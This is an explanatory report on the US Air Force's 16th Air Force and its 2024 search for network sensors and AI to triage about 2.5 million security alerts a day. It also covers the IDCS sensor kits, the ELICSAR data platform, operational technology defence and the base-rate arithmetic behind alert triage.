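# The US Air Force's information warfare command and its search for AI tools and network sensors

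## The command and what it asked for in September 2024

The 16th Air Force, also called Air Forces Cyber, is the US Air Force's command for information warfare, which combines cyber operations, electronic warfare, intelligence and influence against an adversary. It also runs and defends the Air Force's own computer networks. In September 2024 its commander, Lt. Gen. Thomas Hensley, told two trade publications that the command needed better sensors on those networks and artificial intelligence to help sort about 2.5 million security alerts a day. No contract or tender accompanied his remarks.

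### Origin, size and duties

The Air Force created the command on 11 October 2019 by merging two older headquarters at Joint Base San Antonio-Lackland, Texas. The 24th Air Force had run cyber operations, and the 25th had run intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance (ISR), the collection and analysis of information about an adversary. *Air Force integrates missions, strengthens information warfare capabilities* (Bultman, 2019) put the new command's strength at nearly 32,000 military and civilian staff. Gen. Mike Holmes, then head of its parent organisation, Air Combat Command, argued at the ceremony that the intelligence, cyber and information operations communities were each strong alone and would be much stronger together. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *16th Air Force Launches Information Ops for the Digital Age* (2019) opened with the worries of the time, Russian interference in US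 elections and Chinese computer espionage.

The command has grown since, though not steadily. Hensley spoke of 49,000 airmen when he took over on 1 August 2024, according to McGovern's *16th Air Force (AFCYBER) welcomes new commander*. The 16th Air Force's current official description, *Sixteenth Air Force (Air Forces Cyber)*, gives about 45,000 people at 123 locations. Only some of them guard networks, while others collect and analyse intelligence, forecast the weather for the armed forces, or do signals work for the National Security Agency.

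As a numbered air force, a mid-level headquarters that groups several wings, the command belongs to Air Combat Command and trains and equips airmen. It is also the Air Force's component of US Cyber Command, the joint organisation for military cyber operations, which uses those airmen around the world, Hensley told reporters, according to AFCEA's *16th Air Force Positions Itself for Next-Generation Information Warfare With New Commander*. Hensley therefore also heads a joint headquarters that plans and directs cyber operations for Cyber Command, European Command, Space Command and Strategic Command. That work has included defending networks in Europe during the war in Ukraine, protecting the Pentagon networks tied to nuclear systems and helping to secure US elections, DefenseScoop reported.

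The duty that matters for the 2024 request is the commander's role as "Cybersecurity Service Provider" for the Department of the Air Force Information Network, which serves both the Air Force and the Space Force. In principle, this makes the command responsible for dealing with anything suspicious found on a computer at either service's bases.

### Sensors, alerts and triage

By "sensor", Hensley meant a network sensor, not the radar or camera that the word suggests in an air force. The glossary of NIST, the US standards agency, gives two definitions of *sensor*. One is a device whose electrical output represents a physical property such as temperature. The other, which applies here, is a component that monitors and analyses network activity and may also block some of it. This kind of sensor can be a device attached to a network cable or a program on a server.

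Suppose a computer in a base supply office starts sending large files at three in the morning to an address it has never contacted. A sensor records the traffic, and software compares it with a set of rules or with the computer's normal behaviour. The software then issues an alert, an automatic notice that some activity may indicate a compromise. The alert isn't proof, because the cause could be an intruder copying documents or a rescheduled backup. Triage is the first quick review of such alerts, which separates those to dismiss from those a person should examine.

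This work happens in a security operations centre. *11 Strategies of a World-Class Cybersecurity Operations Center* (2022), by MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the US government, describes such a centre as the focal point for detecting, analysing and responding to incidents, and includes triage in the first of its functions. In the Air Force, teams called "cybersecurity service providers" monitor networks around the clock. Separate cyber protection teams bring specialised tools to find intruders in a network and remove them; Breaking Defense's *To 'harmonize' better* (2025) likens them to SWAT teams. In AFCEA's *Air Force Looks To Better Synchronize Defensive Cyber Operations*, Hensley calls the two jobs "persistent monitoring" and "point defense". The daily flood of alerts is mostly a problem for the monitoring teams.

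A process has a human in the loop when a person must act or approve before it continues. How much the person does can vary. *A Unified Framework for Human–AI Collaboration in Security Operations Centers* (2025) lays out different human roles for different levels of AI autonomy, to support people's decisions and relieve "alert fatigue", the loss of attention caused by too many warnings. In Hensley's account of the alerts, the human in the loop was the bottleneck, although in arguments about weapons that person is usually considered the safeguard.

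### The September 2024 interviews

Hensley gave both interviews on 17 September 2024, at the Air Force Association's annual Air, Space and Cyber conference. He had led the command for less than seven weeks, but his official 16th Air Force biography, *Lieutenant General Thomas K. Hensley*, shows a career in intelligence and more than a year as the command's deputy. Albon's *Air Force's information warfare hub seeks high-tech sensors, AI tools* (2024), which Defense News published on 19 September, gives the fuller account of what he wanted. The other account is Breaking Defense's *Air Force cyber official says AI could help DAF* (2024), where "DAF" stands for the Department of the Air Force.

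Behind the request lay about a year of internal work, under the name Phoenix Initiative, on which of the command's many missions mattered most and where they were vulnerable. Three came out on top:

- targeting, which means working out what to strike or disrupt, and how;
- cybersecurity;
- the Distributed Common Ground System (DCGS), the Air Force network of sites that turns ISR data into intelligence.

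Albon reported that the Air Force was then reviewing these missions to decide where it needed new sensors and AI tools and where it could take risks. In practice, taking risks means leaving some systems with the protection they already have.

Hensley argued that because the Air Force would not get more people to work its sensors and systems, it had to understand its networks better, find the key nodes, and put "precision sensors" there for persistent monitoring. A node is a connection point on a network, and a key node is presumably one that much of the traffic crosses or that a mission cannot do without. Hensley did not define "precision sensor" in either interview, but the most likely reading is a sensor that technicians place and tune for one important spot rather than for blanket coverage. The command already operated some of these sensors and wanted more because aircraft and weapons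 depend on a growing mix of classified and unclassified networks.

Hensley also spoke of needing "layers of different weapon systems" to check for malware. The Air Force uses the term "cyberspace weapon system" for equipment for operating and defending networks, so the layers are monitoring tools.

The command also had to handle 2.5 million alerts a day, or about 29 every second. It had high-performance computers and databases to process them, but much of the work still involved people. Hensley wanted AI and machine learning to take over triage and routine data analysis, weed out false alarms, and escalate only what needed human judgement. He told Breaking Defense that the systems in use included ELICSAR, the Air Force's cloud platform for storing and analysing security data, and that the service had not yet added the AI logic that would speed things up.

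Breaking Defense thought such a tool might not be far-fetched in 2024, because the department had already released NIPRGPT, a chatbot similar to ChatGPT, for its own staff. But a chatbot that helps with correspondence shows only that the department can run a language model on a secure system. It is very little evidence that software can find a real intrusion among millions of mostly harmless events.

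"We're not going to mass our way out of this," Hensley told Albon, and he used almost the same words to Breaking Defense. The line runs two claims together. The plainer claim is that the Air Force cannot get more people, and the command's own published figures fit it, having gone from 49,000 in August 2024 to about 45,000 two years later. (Those totals include weather forecasters and linguists, so they are only a rough guide to the number of network defenders.)

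The stronger claim is that extra people would not be enough even if the Air Force could get them. Its strength depends on how many of the 2.5 million alerts a person ever looks at, which Hensley did not say. If somebody spent one minute on each, the job would fill more than 5,000 eight-hour shifts every day, too many to cover by hiring. But if the existing computers already discarded all but one in a thousand, about fifty analysts could spend ten minutes on each of the remaining 2,500. Hensley said people were still in the loop for much of the work, which suggests that they looked at well over 2,500 alerts but does not show how many. He also expected the number of alerts to rise as the department connected more weapon systems and battle management systems, which would strengthen his case either way.

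The case for the sensors relies on the AI working, because every new sensor produces more alerts. If the Air Force bought sensors without improving triage, it would add to the backlog that Hensley wanted AI to relieve.

Albon attributes around 2.5 million alerts a day to the command, while Breaking Defense attributes nearly 2.5 million to the whole Department of the Air Force, including the Space Force. Both probably describe the same alerts, since the command provides cybersecurity for the entire department's network. Hensley gave the round number aloud and did not define an alert. Different tools can raise several notices about a single event, so the figure is useful for little more than a sense of scale.

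Hensley's predecessor, Lt. Gen. Kevin Kennedy, who led the command from July 2022, had already picked out cyber defence and the sorting of ISR data as two early uses for AI, as Defense Daily's *16th Air Force Commander* reported. Hensley added a figure for the workload and said bluntly that staffing would not cover it. He said the command was talking to industry and might have a funding request ready the following year. He did not announce a competition, price or delivery date.

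### Why August 2026 is the wrong date

On 26 August 2026, Hensley presented a plan for defending networks against attacks run by AI, according to Guzman's *16th Air Force Advances Cyber Defenses* and Breaking Defense's *With AI hackers in mind, Air Forces Cyber develops defensive 'campaign plan'*. That plan is separate from the September 2024 request, which some accounts wrongly date to August 2026.

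Public notices also don't show the command issuing a formal solicitation for sensors and AI that month. The command does have a standing invitation to companies, under which it publishes specific calls as needs arise. The invitation opened on 8 November 2022, well before the interviews, according to a notice preserved in SAM Daily's *16th Air Force Commercial Solutions Opening* (2022). One call was for an "AI-enabled enterprise security operations center", close to what Hensley had described, but HigherGov's *16th Air Force Commercial Solutions Opening* (2026) gives its deadline as 1 April 2026. Another call followed that spring and included AI-driven cyber defence among many other needs, according to OrangeSlices AI's *Air Force Opens New CSO for Cyber, AI, Cloud, and Enterprise Modernization*.

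By November 2026 the standing notice, *16th Air Force Commercial Solutions Opening*, listed twelve calls, all closed. The twelfth was about computer modelling of fluid flow. The dated amendments were from June and October, and one October change replaced "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence".

The nearest match from August itself is an Air Force request for information, which *Air Force Issues RFI for Sensor Agnostic Emulator Trainer* (Camden, 2026) reported on the 19th. It has "sensor" in its title and concerns DCGS, one of Hensley's three priorities. However, the request was for a training simulator, and the sensors are simulated data feeds for students to practise on.

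## Sensors on base networks and the platform that stores their data

### One connection, from sensor to analyst

Technicians can monitor the computer in the base supply office that sends out large files at three in the morning by setting the office's switch, the box that joins its cables, to pass a copy of all the computer's traffic to a sensor. Because the sensor works on a copy, it neither slows the files down nor stops them. (Some sensors sit in the path of the traffic and can block it, but a faulty one can take the whole office offline.) Technicians can also install a program on the computer itself to record things that never cross the cable, such as which user was logged in and which program opened the connection.

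Defenders want both network sensors and records from individual computers because most network traffic is now encrypted. A network sensor can still record an encrypted connection's two addresses, time and amount of data, but not its contents. For example, it could show that five gigabytes left the supply office, but only the computer's records could show that the data were maintenance manuals.

Software then uses two main methods to decide whether any of this activity deserves an alert. Signature detection compares the activity with a list of known signs of an attack, such as an address that an intruder used last year or a string of bytes from a known piece of malware. A match is quick to find and easy to explain, because the analyst can see from the rule what is wrong. But somebody must have seen the attack before and written the rule, and an intruder can get around a rule about an address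 by renting a new server.

Anomaly detection needs no earlier sighting. The software builds a statistical picture of normal behaviour and flags departures from it. In the simplest version, it takes the amount of data *x* that the computer sent tonight, subtracts the usual amount *μ*, and divides by the usual night-to-night variation *σ*:

$$z = \frac{x - \mu}{\sigma}$$

If the supply computer normally sends 200 megabytes a night, with a standard deviation of 50, then a night of 5,000 megabytes scores (5,000 − 200) / 50 = 96, well above an alert threshold of 3. However, the score measures only how unusual the night was, so a rescheduled backup of the same size would also score 96. An intruder could also avoid an alert by taking an extra 50 megabytes a night, which scores about 1 and moves the same amount of data in a little over three months. If the theft was already under way when the software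 was learning what normal traffic looked like, the baseline includes it.

Commercial products measure many things at once, and they use better statistics than this because network traffic doesn't follow a bell curve. With these products too, a lower threshold catches more of the patient intruders but produces more false alarms, which add to what Hensley wanted AI to sort.

An alert on an Air Force network may reach the crews of a system called Air Force Cyberspace Defense, which monitors the service's classified and unclassified networks. The crews watch real-time alerts from network sensors, research anomalous activity and search through past traffic, according to Air Combat Command's *Air Force Cyberspace Defense*. The records have to go to a central store because that search may need to cover more than one base. An analyst looking at the supply-office alert, for example, will want to know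 whether any other computer, at any base, has contacted the same address. If forty machines at nine bases all began doing so the night after a software update, the update is probably the cause. The analyst has a reason to keep investigating if only one machine did and it belongs to someone who handles aircraft parts.

A store also lets analysts search past activity. When an intelligence agency identifies a hostile server in June, they can check whether anything on the network communicated with it in March. However good their search software is, they can only search the data they had room to store. A single one-gigabit-per-second link at full capacity carries about 10.8 terabytes a day, so defenders commonly keep full contents for a short time and brief records of who contacted whom for much longer.

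### Choosing what to watch

A network sensor monitors only the traffic that passes the point where it is installed. On a base with fifty buildings and one gateway to the outside world, a sensor at the gateway would catch files that an intruder sent out from a supply computer. It would miss the intruder moving from that computer to one in the next building, because that traffic never leaves the base. Catching that move would take a sensor inside the base network, and covering every such move could take dozens of sensors.

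"Buying sensors to cover everything in our ecosystem is cost prohibitive," Hensley said at a defence intelligence conference in 2024, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force's new cloud-based cyber defense system to protect 'soft underbelly'* (2024). Instead, airmen would first carry out a "terrain analysis", a cybersecurity evaluation of the network, and then place sensors only on the key terrain. He called this "precision sensor deployment". "Precision" here refers to where the sensors are placed, and the sensors themselves may be quite ordinary.

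The argument for placing sensors beside important systems is that intruders usually want something specific. Someone who breaks into the supply office to get aircraft data must eventually connect to the systems that hold it, and a sensor beside those systems will record the connection wherever the break-in began. This depends on the defenders correctly guessing what the intruder is after and having an accurate, current map of the network. An intruder who only wants to stay hidden until a war starts may never pass a sensor.

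Producing the map is a considerable obstacle. In the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2022, Congress required the armed forces to map the parts of their networks on which critical missions depend. (US fiscal years begin the previous October.) A small Air Force programme, with a request of $10.1 million for fiscal 2026, does some of this mapping and builds dashboards to display the results. *Cyberspace and DoDIN Operations*, a budget-request summary by HigherGov, a company that tracks federal spending, shows the programme starting with the Pacific and beginning to map missions worldwide only in fiscal 2026. Other offices may have mapped other places earlier, but if this programme is typical, Hensley was asking for precisely placed sensors at least a year before the Air Force planned to start on much of the map.

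Defenders can also move sensors to where they are needed. Lt. Gen. Timothy Haugh, who led the command in 2021, described three ways to get more data about a system that worried an operational commander (Pomerleau, 2021, *Air Force cyber defense taking aim at core weapon systems*). He could send a cyber protection team with additional sensors, work with the local wing's defenders, or use the cybersecurity provider for the office that manages the weapon. Sending a team suits a temporary concern, such as a warning about one type of aircraft, but the extra coverage presumably ends when the team leaves. Hensley wanted persistent monitoring, which requires permanently installed equipment.

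### The Integrated Defensive Cyberspace System

The equipment the Air Force has in mind is the Integrated Defensive Cyberspace System (IDCS), a set of kits whose sensors collect, process and combine data from base networks. The project was under way before Hensley took command. Cooper (2023) reported in *AFLMC Requests Information on Integrated Defensive Cyberspace System Integrator Services Requirement* that the Air Force Life Cycle Management Center, which develops and buys the service's equipment, was looking for an integrator for IDCS in July 2023. An integrator makes separately built parts work together, and several software and hardware teams were working on IDCS under different contracts.

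IDCS is meant to replace two older systems, the Cyberspace Vulnerability Assessment/Hunter (CVA/H) and a family of fly-away kits known as IOP-FAK. A fly-away kit is portable equipment that a team can take to the site of a problem. HigherGov's *AF Defensive Cyberspace Operations*, another budget summary, describes the vulnerability assessment work as "defensive sorties" that find and reduce threats around the world. The term comes from flying, and the work follows a similar pattern, with a team going out, hunting for threats and returning.

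Breaking Defense reported that airmen using the older systems could share what they found, but not through a cloud. With IDCS, data travels from the kit through a cloud platform to the Air Force's main data platform, where other people can analyse it. In the supply-office case, an analyst at a second base could search for the suspicious address without waiting for the first base to send a report. This is an improvement if the records arrive promptly and in a common format, but it doesn't make any individual sensor better at distinguishing a theft from a backup.

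Hensley's goal was two IDCS kits at every Air Force base. Department of the Air Force (2026) slides for a March 2026 industry briefing give 186 main operating bases in connection with another network project, so his goal would require about 370 kits, a rough estimate. Budget summaries describe both mobile IDCS kits for travelling and local teams and fixed systems for all bases, and Hensley did not say how each type counted towards the two per base.

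He did say that the new kits were "bigger and more expensive" than the old ones, without giving a price. The budget doesn't supply one either, since IDCS shares both of its main budget lines with other programmes. The purchasing line also pays for offensive cyber equipment, training classrooms and a range for rehearsing information operations, according to HigherGov's *C3 Countermeasures*. The research line includes a separate project on cyber defence technology. Totals for the two lines therefore set the scale of the spending and no more:

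| Fiscal year | Research line that includes IDCS | Purchasing line that includes IDCS |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $16.2 million | $137.4 million |
| 2024 | $113.1 million | $141.9 million |
| 2025 | $113.2 million (requested) | $100.6 million |
| 2026 | $131.7 million (forecast in 2024) | $116.4 million (requested) |

The U.S. Air Force's *AF Defensive Cyberspace Operations* (2019) forecast $15.1 million in research money for 2024, and Congress provided more than seven times that amount. Yet Hensley said in 2024 that the date for replacing the old systems depended on when the Air Force got "sustained funding". Both can be true because research money pays for designing and improving a system, while putting hundreds of kits on bases takes purchasing money year after year. The purchasing line fell by more than a quarter in 2025, though it isn't clear from the totals how much of that fall, if any,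 affected IDCS.

In 2023 the Air Force Life Cycle Management Center expected IDCS to be fully underway by the middle or end of fiscal 2024 (September 2024 at the latest). Breaking Defense already judged the project to be behind schedule when Hensley spoke, and later notices suggest that it slipped much further. By July 2025 the center was asking which companies could develop, field and sustain a platform "similar to the IDCS", under the name SPARTAN. The work would include prototyping the new IDCS architecture and maintaining systems already in use, among them CVA/H, one of the two that IDCS is supposed to replace.

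The March 2026 slides list IDCS among upcoming business opportunities, with a "release" planned between April and June 2026. They describe it as a remedy for a "shortfall in sensor data", which is close to Hensley's complaint eighteen months earlier. Since the slides were for prospective contractors, the release was most likely an invitation to bid for development work rather than a delivery to bases. On 11 May, within the planned release period, the Air Force Life Cycle Management Center announced that the SPARTAN inquiry had ended. Agencies end such inquiries both when they are ready to buy and when they have changed their minds, so the notice is weak evidence of whether the Air Force will go ahead.

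The Air Force does not appear to have published how many IDCS kits it has delivered. Some equipment is probably in place, because the service has budgeted for it for at least two years and planned its Pacific dashboards around data from IDCS sensors. A budget summary mentions fixed systems "deployed to all Department of the Air Force bases," but this describes what the money is for rather than what has been installed. The service was still lining up developers in 2026, so two kits per base appears to be a goal it had not yet met.

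### Mission defense teams

Mission defense teams use the kits at each base. Each team belongs to a base or wing and protects particular missions there, for example by defending the computers associated with its aircraft. These local teams supplement the crews that monitor networks remotely and the cyber protection teams that travel.

The Air Force began forming these teams in the second half of the 2010s. In *Securing the cyber mission*, Aronson dates one early team, in the 747th Communications Squadron, to 2017. Communications squadrons traditionally keep a base's phones and computers running, and Aronson describes the new teams as a way to move these squadrons into operations. The airmen came largely from existing units, as the title of C4ISRNet's *Air Force squeezes new cyber defense teams out of its communications squadrons* suggests. A typical team has eight people, or more if it has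 to deploy or work around the clock.

The KC-46A tanker is a good example of what the teams defend. It has data links to larger military networks, and aircraft without such links can get mission updates through it. This usefulness also makes the tanker a prime target, according to an article distributed by DVIDS, the US military's media service. A team that works beside a tanker squadron can ask whether odd traffic from a maintenance laptop is normal there, which a distant analyst might not know. To get this kind of context, the teams work closely with the people who operate the weapons and with intelligence leaders, according to AFCEA's *Defensive Teams Help Protect the Air Force Mission*.

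In *Improving the U.S. Air Force's Cyber Defense Strategy* (2024), Col. Anthony Franks presents the teams as units that the Air Force created to defend its connected systems under a layered model. Automated or partly automated tools block what intrusions they can, human defenders look for adversaries who have got through, and the service keeps its systems able to recover and improve during a conflict. This approach suits old aircraft particularly well. Haugh observed in 2021 that many weapon systems predate modern cyber threats from states such as Russia and China. When engineers can't easily rebuild a system's computers, human monitoring is one of the few protections left.

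Staffing is the weak point, because one eight-person team at each of 186 bases would require nearly 1,500 people, and bases with several important missions might want more than one team. Training has also been uneven. Col. Jeffrey Phillips, who commanded the 67th Cyberspace Wing, told C4ISRNet that protection teams had visited bases where the local defenders had not yet been trained. He saw a benefit in this, because both kinds of team used the same equipment and the visitors could help the local defenders learn. Under IDCS, the Air Force still buys the same mobile kits for both.

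Two kits per base are useful only if the base has airmen who can run them. Hensley had said that he would not get more people for the sensors he already had. The IDCS plans address this partly through automation, and the research programme calls for "automated decision-making" alongside cooperation between people and machines. It is hard to tell from outside how far that had got by the end of 2026.

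### ELICSAR and VALAR

Data from the kits goes into the Enterprise Logging Ingest and Cyber Situational Awareness Refinery (ELICSAR), a government-owned platform. ELICSAR collects logs, the running records that computers and sensors keep of their own activity, and lets analysts search them and perform calculations across them to find advanced threats.

Enlighten IT Consulting, a Maryland company, won a competitive, fixed-price contract worth $66.3 million to provide and develop ELICSAR, according to AFCEA's *Enlighten IT is Providing Cyber Situational Awareness for Big Data Platforms*. The Air Force committed $17.3 million at the start, from its fiscal 2021 budget, and expected the work to finish on 31 March 2024. Hensley listed ELICSAR among the systems in use six months after that date, so an extension or some other arrangement must have kept it running.

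The contract covered unclassified, secret and top secret versions of the platform. The supply-office computer is on an unclassified network, but the knowledge that a foreign intelligence service uses the address the computer contacted may be top secret, because revealing it could expose how American spies found out. An analyst needs both the network records and the intelligence to spot the suspicious connection and explain it. One way to combine them is to copy the unclassified records up to the classified platform, since moving secret information down is much harder. A platform that works at all three levels makes this possible, but it also requires running three protected environments instead of one.

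ELICSAR is the Air Force's version of the Unified Platform, a shared design within US Cyber Command's wider set of systems for cyber operations. In the same 2021 interview, reported by Pomerleau, Haugh credited the Unified Platform with letting defensive teams from different services share data faster and respond better. In principle, an Army team should be able to use what an Air Force sensor finds.

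In November 2025 the Air Force Life Cycle Management Center went back to industry about ELICSAR with a notice titled "Vulnerability Assessment & Learning - Automated Remediation", or VALAR (*Request for Information*, 2025). A vulnerability assessment looks for weaknesses before an intruder uses them, such as a server that lacks last month's security update. In automated remediation, software fixes those weaknesses by installing the update or closing the exposed connection, without waiting for a technician. If it worked, it would also reduce the analysts' workload, because an intruder who can't get in sets off fewer alerts.

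Automation appears only in the notice's title. In the description, the Air Force seeks companies that can deploy, develop and sustain cloud storage and analysis on ELICSAR, at unclassified and classified levels. This is much the same work that Enlighten IT had been doing. It looks as if the Air Force mainly wanted someone to keep running and building the platform, and hoped to add automatic repair to it. The last version of the notice, dated 20 November, gave companies until 25 November to reply.

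The request is more detailed about the link with IDCS. Companies would have to make ELICSAR work with a smaller set of tools inside the IDCS kits, called the Lower Echelon Analytic Platform - Tactical. These tools store and transport data and analyze it at the "edge", meaning at the base, near the sensor that collects it, rather than in a distant cloud. The kit at the supply office's base could keep the bulky raw records, run a first analysis and send on only the important parts. If an attack cut the base off, the local team would still have its own data. A few busy gigabit links would soon swamp the connection if the base sent everything to the cloud, though that would be simpler for analysts.

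The more data a kit filters out at the base, the less the central platform has for comparing one base with another, and the more the result depends on rules written before the attack. The VALAR description leaves open how much data should stay at the edge. A request for information doesn't commit the government to buy anything, and no contract award under the VALAR name seems to have been made public.

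### Operational technology

Operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment such as power, water and fuel systems, is harder to monitor than a base's office networks. In some ways it also matters more, because an air base that can manage for a day without email can't launch many aircraft without fuel pumps or runway lights.

The controller for a fuel pump is a small industrial computer that may have been running for twenty years. It often has no room for a monitoring program, and installing one could end the manufacturer's support. Technicians can't safely query it remotely as they would an office computer, because older controllers sometimes crash when they receive unexpected messages. Analyzing a copy of its traffic is safer, but the controller may communicate over a separate line that never passes a sensor on the main network.

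Even a well-placed sensor, if it was built for email and web traffic, can't decode many of the protocols, or message formats, that industrial equipment uses. An attack is even harder to detect when the damaging message is valid, because "close the valve" looks the same on the network whether the operator or an intruder sent it. To recognise the intruder's command, the software needs information about the plant, such as a rule that nobody should close that valve while a truck is filling.

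Anomaly detection works much better on control equipment than on an office network because the equipment's traffic is so regular. A pump controller may exchange the same few messages with the same two devices every second for years, so a single message from a new address is worth investigating. Deciding how to respond is harder. Disconnecting the supply-office computer inconveniences a clerk, but disconnecting the pump controller might stop the fuel, which could be what the intruder wanted. Any automated repair of the VALAR kind would need much tighter limits on this equipment.

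The command made operational technology one of its public themes in late summer 2026. *16th Air Force Accelerates OT Cyber Defense to Secure Warfighting Systems* (Guzman, 2026) cites a warning from the US civilian cybersecurity agency, which had seen malicious activity against more than 100 internet-exposed systems in the country's water and wastewater sector in July alone. Those systems are civilian, but the threat also applies to military bases, which need water and may well buy it from the local utility.

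Most of the response involves training and certifying people. Working with US Cyber Command, the information warfare command wrote a joint qualification record, a common standard for certifying defenders of operational technology, in two months instead of the usual eighteen. It plans to offer the certification to the other services. It is also setting up a dedicated school and using the Joint Electric Power Range, a simulation environment where defenders can practise against live attacks. The range makes good sense because trainees can learn without putting a working base's power supply at risk. The speed of the new standard is harder to judge. Two months is quick for a military bureaucracy, but that is only the time taken to write the standard, and Guzman does not say how many people have qualified.

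The command is working with the Department of Energy's national laboratories on the security and resilience of industrial control systems, including those that utilities use to supervise equipment across many sites. The laboratories are a sensible choice of partner because much of the problem is understanding how power systems behave. The command is also talking to companies and universities about using AI, machine learning and automation to protect weapon systems. It plans to share "threat telemetry", or data about attacks, with other agencies, but it can share only what sensors on equipment such as pumps, breakers and water mains have recorded. Guzman reports that the Air Force's office for control-system resilience provides money and oversight, but doesn't mention any purchase of sensors for such equipment.

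## Using AI to sort 2.5 million alerts a day

Reviewing 2.5 million alerts at one minute each would take about 41,700 hours a day, or some 5,200 eight-hour shifts. Covering those shifts, allowing for weekends and leave, would require roughly 8,600 analysts, close to a fifth of the command's 45,000 people. A minute might be enough to read an alert and glance at one log, but not to work out why a supply-office computer had sent files to a strange address at three in the morning.

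The command can't be reviewing all 2.5 million alerts a day, so it must already set most of them aside, through software or out of habit. The value of the AI filter Hensley wanted depends on how few alerts it passes on and how many real intrusions it discards.

### Why rare attacks make sorting hard

Engineers usually describe a detector by two rates. The detection rate is the share of real attacks that it flags, and the false positive rate is the share of harmless events that it wrongly flags. The analyst at the receiving end cares more about the positive predictive value, which is the share of flagged events that are real. Bayes' formula gives this value from the two rates, provided one also knows how common real attacks are:

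$$P(R \mid F) = \frac{P(F \mid R)\,P(R)}{P(F \mid R)\,P(R) + P(F \mid H)\,P(H)}$$

*R* stands for a real attack, *H* for a harmless event and *F* for a flag. *P*(*F* | *R*) is the detection rate, *P*(*F* | *H*) is the false positive rate, and *P*(*R*) is the base rate, the share of all events that are real attacks.

The Air Force has not said how many of its alerts turn out to be real, so this example assumes that 25 of the 2.5 million are real and that a detector catches 99% of them with a false positive rate of 0.1%. Each day the detector would flag about 25 real alerts and 2,500 harmless ones, so about 1% of the alerts it flags would be real. To raise that share to about half, the false positive rate would have to fall to 0.001%.

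| Real alerts a day (assumed) | False positive rate (assumed) | Harmless alerts flagged | Real alerts flagged | Share of flagged alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 1% | 25,000 | 25 | 0.1% |
| 25 | 0.1% | 2,500 | 25 | 1% |
| 25 | 0.01% | 250 | 25 | 9% |
| 25 | 0.001% | 25 | 25 | 50% |
| 250 | 0.1% | 2,500 | 248 | 9% |

Raising the detection rate from 99% to 100% would hardly change this share, because it would add only one real alert every four days. Overall accuracy is not a useful measure either, because a program that dismissed every alert would be 99.999% accurate.

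Stefan Axelsson worked this out for computer security in 2000, in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*. The base-rate fallacy is the common mistake of judging a test by its accuracy without considering how rare its target is. Axelsson imagined a small site with a few dozen computers, a million log records a day and two intrusions a day, each leaving traces in ten records. Even a detector that caught every intrusion would need a false positive rate of about 0.001% for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. Axelsson compared this target with published test results, one set of which came from simulated traffic modelled partly on a large US Air Force base. Several detectors, including all the anomaly detectors, had false positive rates between ten and a thousand times too high. The best signature detectors came close to the target. Erbacher (2022), of the US Army Research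 Laboratory, found in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* that the problem persisted and that the field was still unclear about how low a "low" false alarm rate has to be.

Even if only 1% of its alerts are real, the hypothetical detector could still help with triage, because it cuts the queue from 2.5 million to about 2,500, which some fifty analysts could handle. Axelsson worried about how the other 99%, the false alarms, would affect those analysts. Studies of operators in power stations and paper mills suggested that most people lose faith in an alarm that is wrong half the time, and Axelsson thought a security officer would soon learn to ignore it altogether. This was an educated guess, since there were no experiments on security staff at the time.

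Base rates at real monitoring centres are roughly this low. In *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers*, Yang, Chen and colleagues studied 115 million alerts from the US National Center for Supercomputing Applications and could tie only 0.01% to successful attacks. That is ten times the rate assumed above and matches the last row of the table, but one hacked database server raised 1,101 of the roughly 1,150 alerts involved. In *Ruling the Unruly*, Teuwen and Zambon (2025) counted 42 incidents against about 30 million alerts at two clients of a commercial monitoring centre, or one for every 700,000 alerts. At that rate the Air Force would have three or four incidents a day.

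Most of the remaining alerts aren't sensor errors. Yang and colleagues attributed at least 49% of recent alerts to "benign triggers", where a rule correctly matched a suspicious pattern that had a legitimate explanation, such as a security firm that the centre had hired to probe its defences. Another 27% were attacks that failed. Security staff interviewed for *99% False Positives*, by Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic, also attributed most of their false positives to benign triggers. So a program that sorts alerts needs information about what is normal at that particular organisation as well as what an attack looks like, and often nobody has written down what is normal.

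### Removing duplicates and grouping alerts

The cheapest method uses ordinary software, without AI, to delete exact repeats and then group alerts triggered by the same rule on the same computer within a short time. If a computer in the supply office triggers the same rule every ten seconds for an hour, an analyst opens one incident instead of 360 alerts.

*CT0* (2026), a paper mainly about a language model for cybersecurity, grouped 1.59 million recorded alerts by computer, rule and five-minute window. This produced 47,064 groups, a 34-fold reduction. At the same ratio, the Air Force's 2.5 million alerts a day would become about 74,000 groups. The actual reduction might be smaller, because Hensley's figure may already exclude duplicates.

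As well as saving time, grouping alerts can expose threats that analysts would miss if they looked at each alert alone, according to an argument cited in *A Graph-Based Approach to Alert Contextualisation in Security Operations Centres* (2025). A failed login, a new administrator account and a large transfer are each routine, but they are worrying when they happen on one machine in one night. The software can link them only if it can identify the machine in all three records, which it can't do if one tool logs the machine's name and another logs a network address that changes every day.

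Grouping also loses information. At the supercomputing centre, a scan of 200 computers became a single alert that didn't list the computers. Yang and colleagues could identify the targets for only about half of the alerts, and had to recover the rest from connection logs that the centre deletes after two years. A real attack can also end up in a large group of harmless alerts and be dismissed when an analyst closes the group.

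### Scoring alerts by past decisions

In supervised scoring, a model learns from alerts that people have already judged. *Automated Alert Classification and Triage (AACT)* (Turcotte, Labrèche and Paquette, 2025) describes a system of this kind at Sophos, which monitors networks for its clients. The system scores each new alert by how analysts have treated alerts of the same type, or about the same user or machine, both recently and over a longer period, and by how rare the alert is. It closes alerts with low enough scores and ranks the rest for a person to review. Each analyst's decision then feeds into later scores.

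If analysts had closed the last five transfer alerts from the supply office as backups, the sixth would probably get a low score. That saves time if the sixth is also a backup, but the score would be wrong if an intruder had noticed the backups and transferred data at the same hour.

AACT has the best evidence on real alerts of any system here. In six months of live use, it processed about 3.1 million alerts and automatically closed 61% of them, with a false negative rate of 1.36%. That rate normally means the share of alerts worth investigating that the system wrongly closed. In the six months of data that Turcotte and colleagues used to develop the system, about 13% of alerts led to an investigation. If the live alerts were similar, a 1.36% rate would mean roughly 5,700 wrongly closed alerts. The number of missed attacks should be lower, because an investigation typically gathered about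 five alerts, and for many of the wrongly closed ones, another alert from the same investigation would have reached an analyst.

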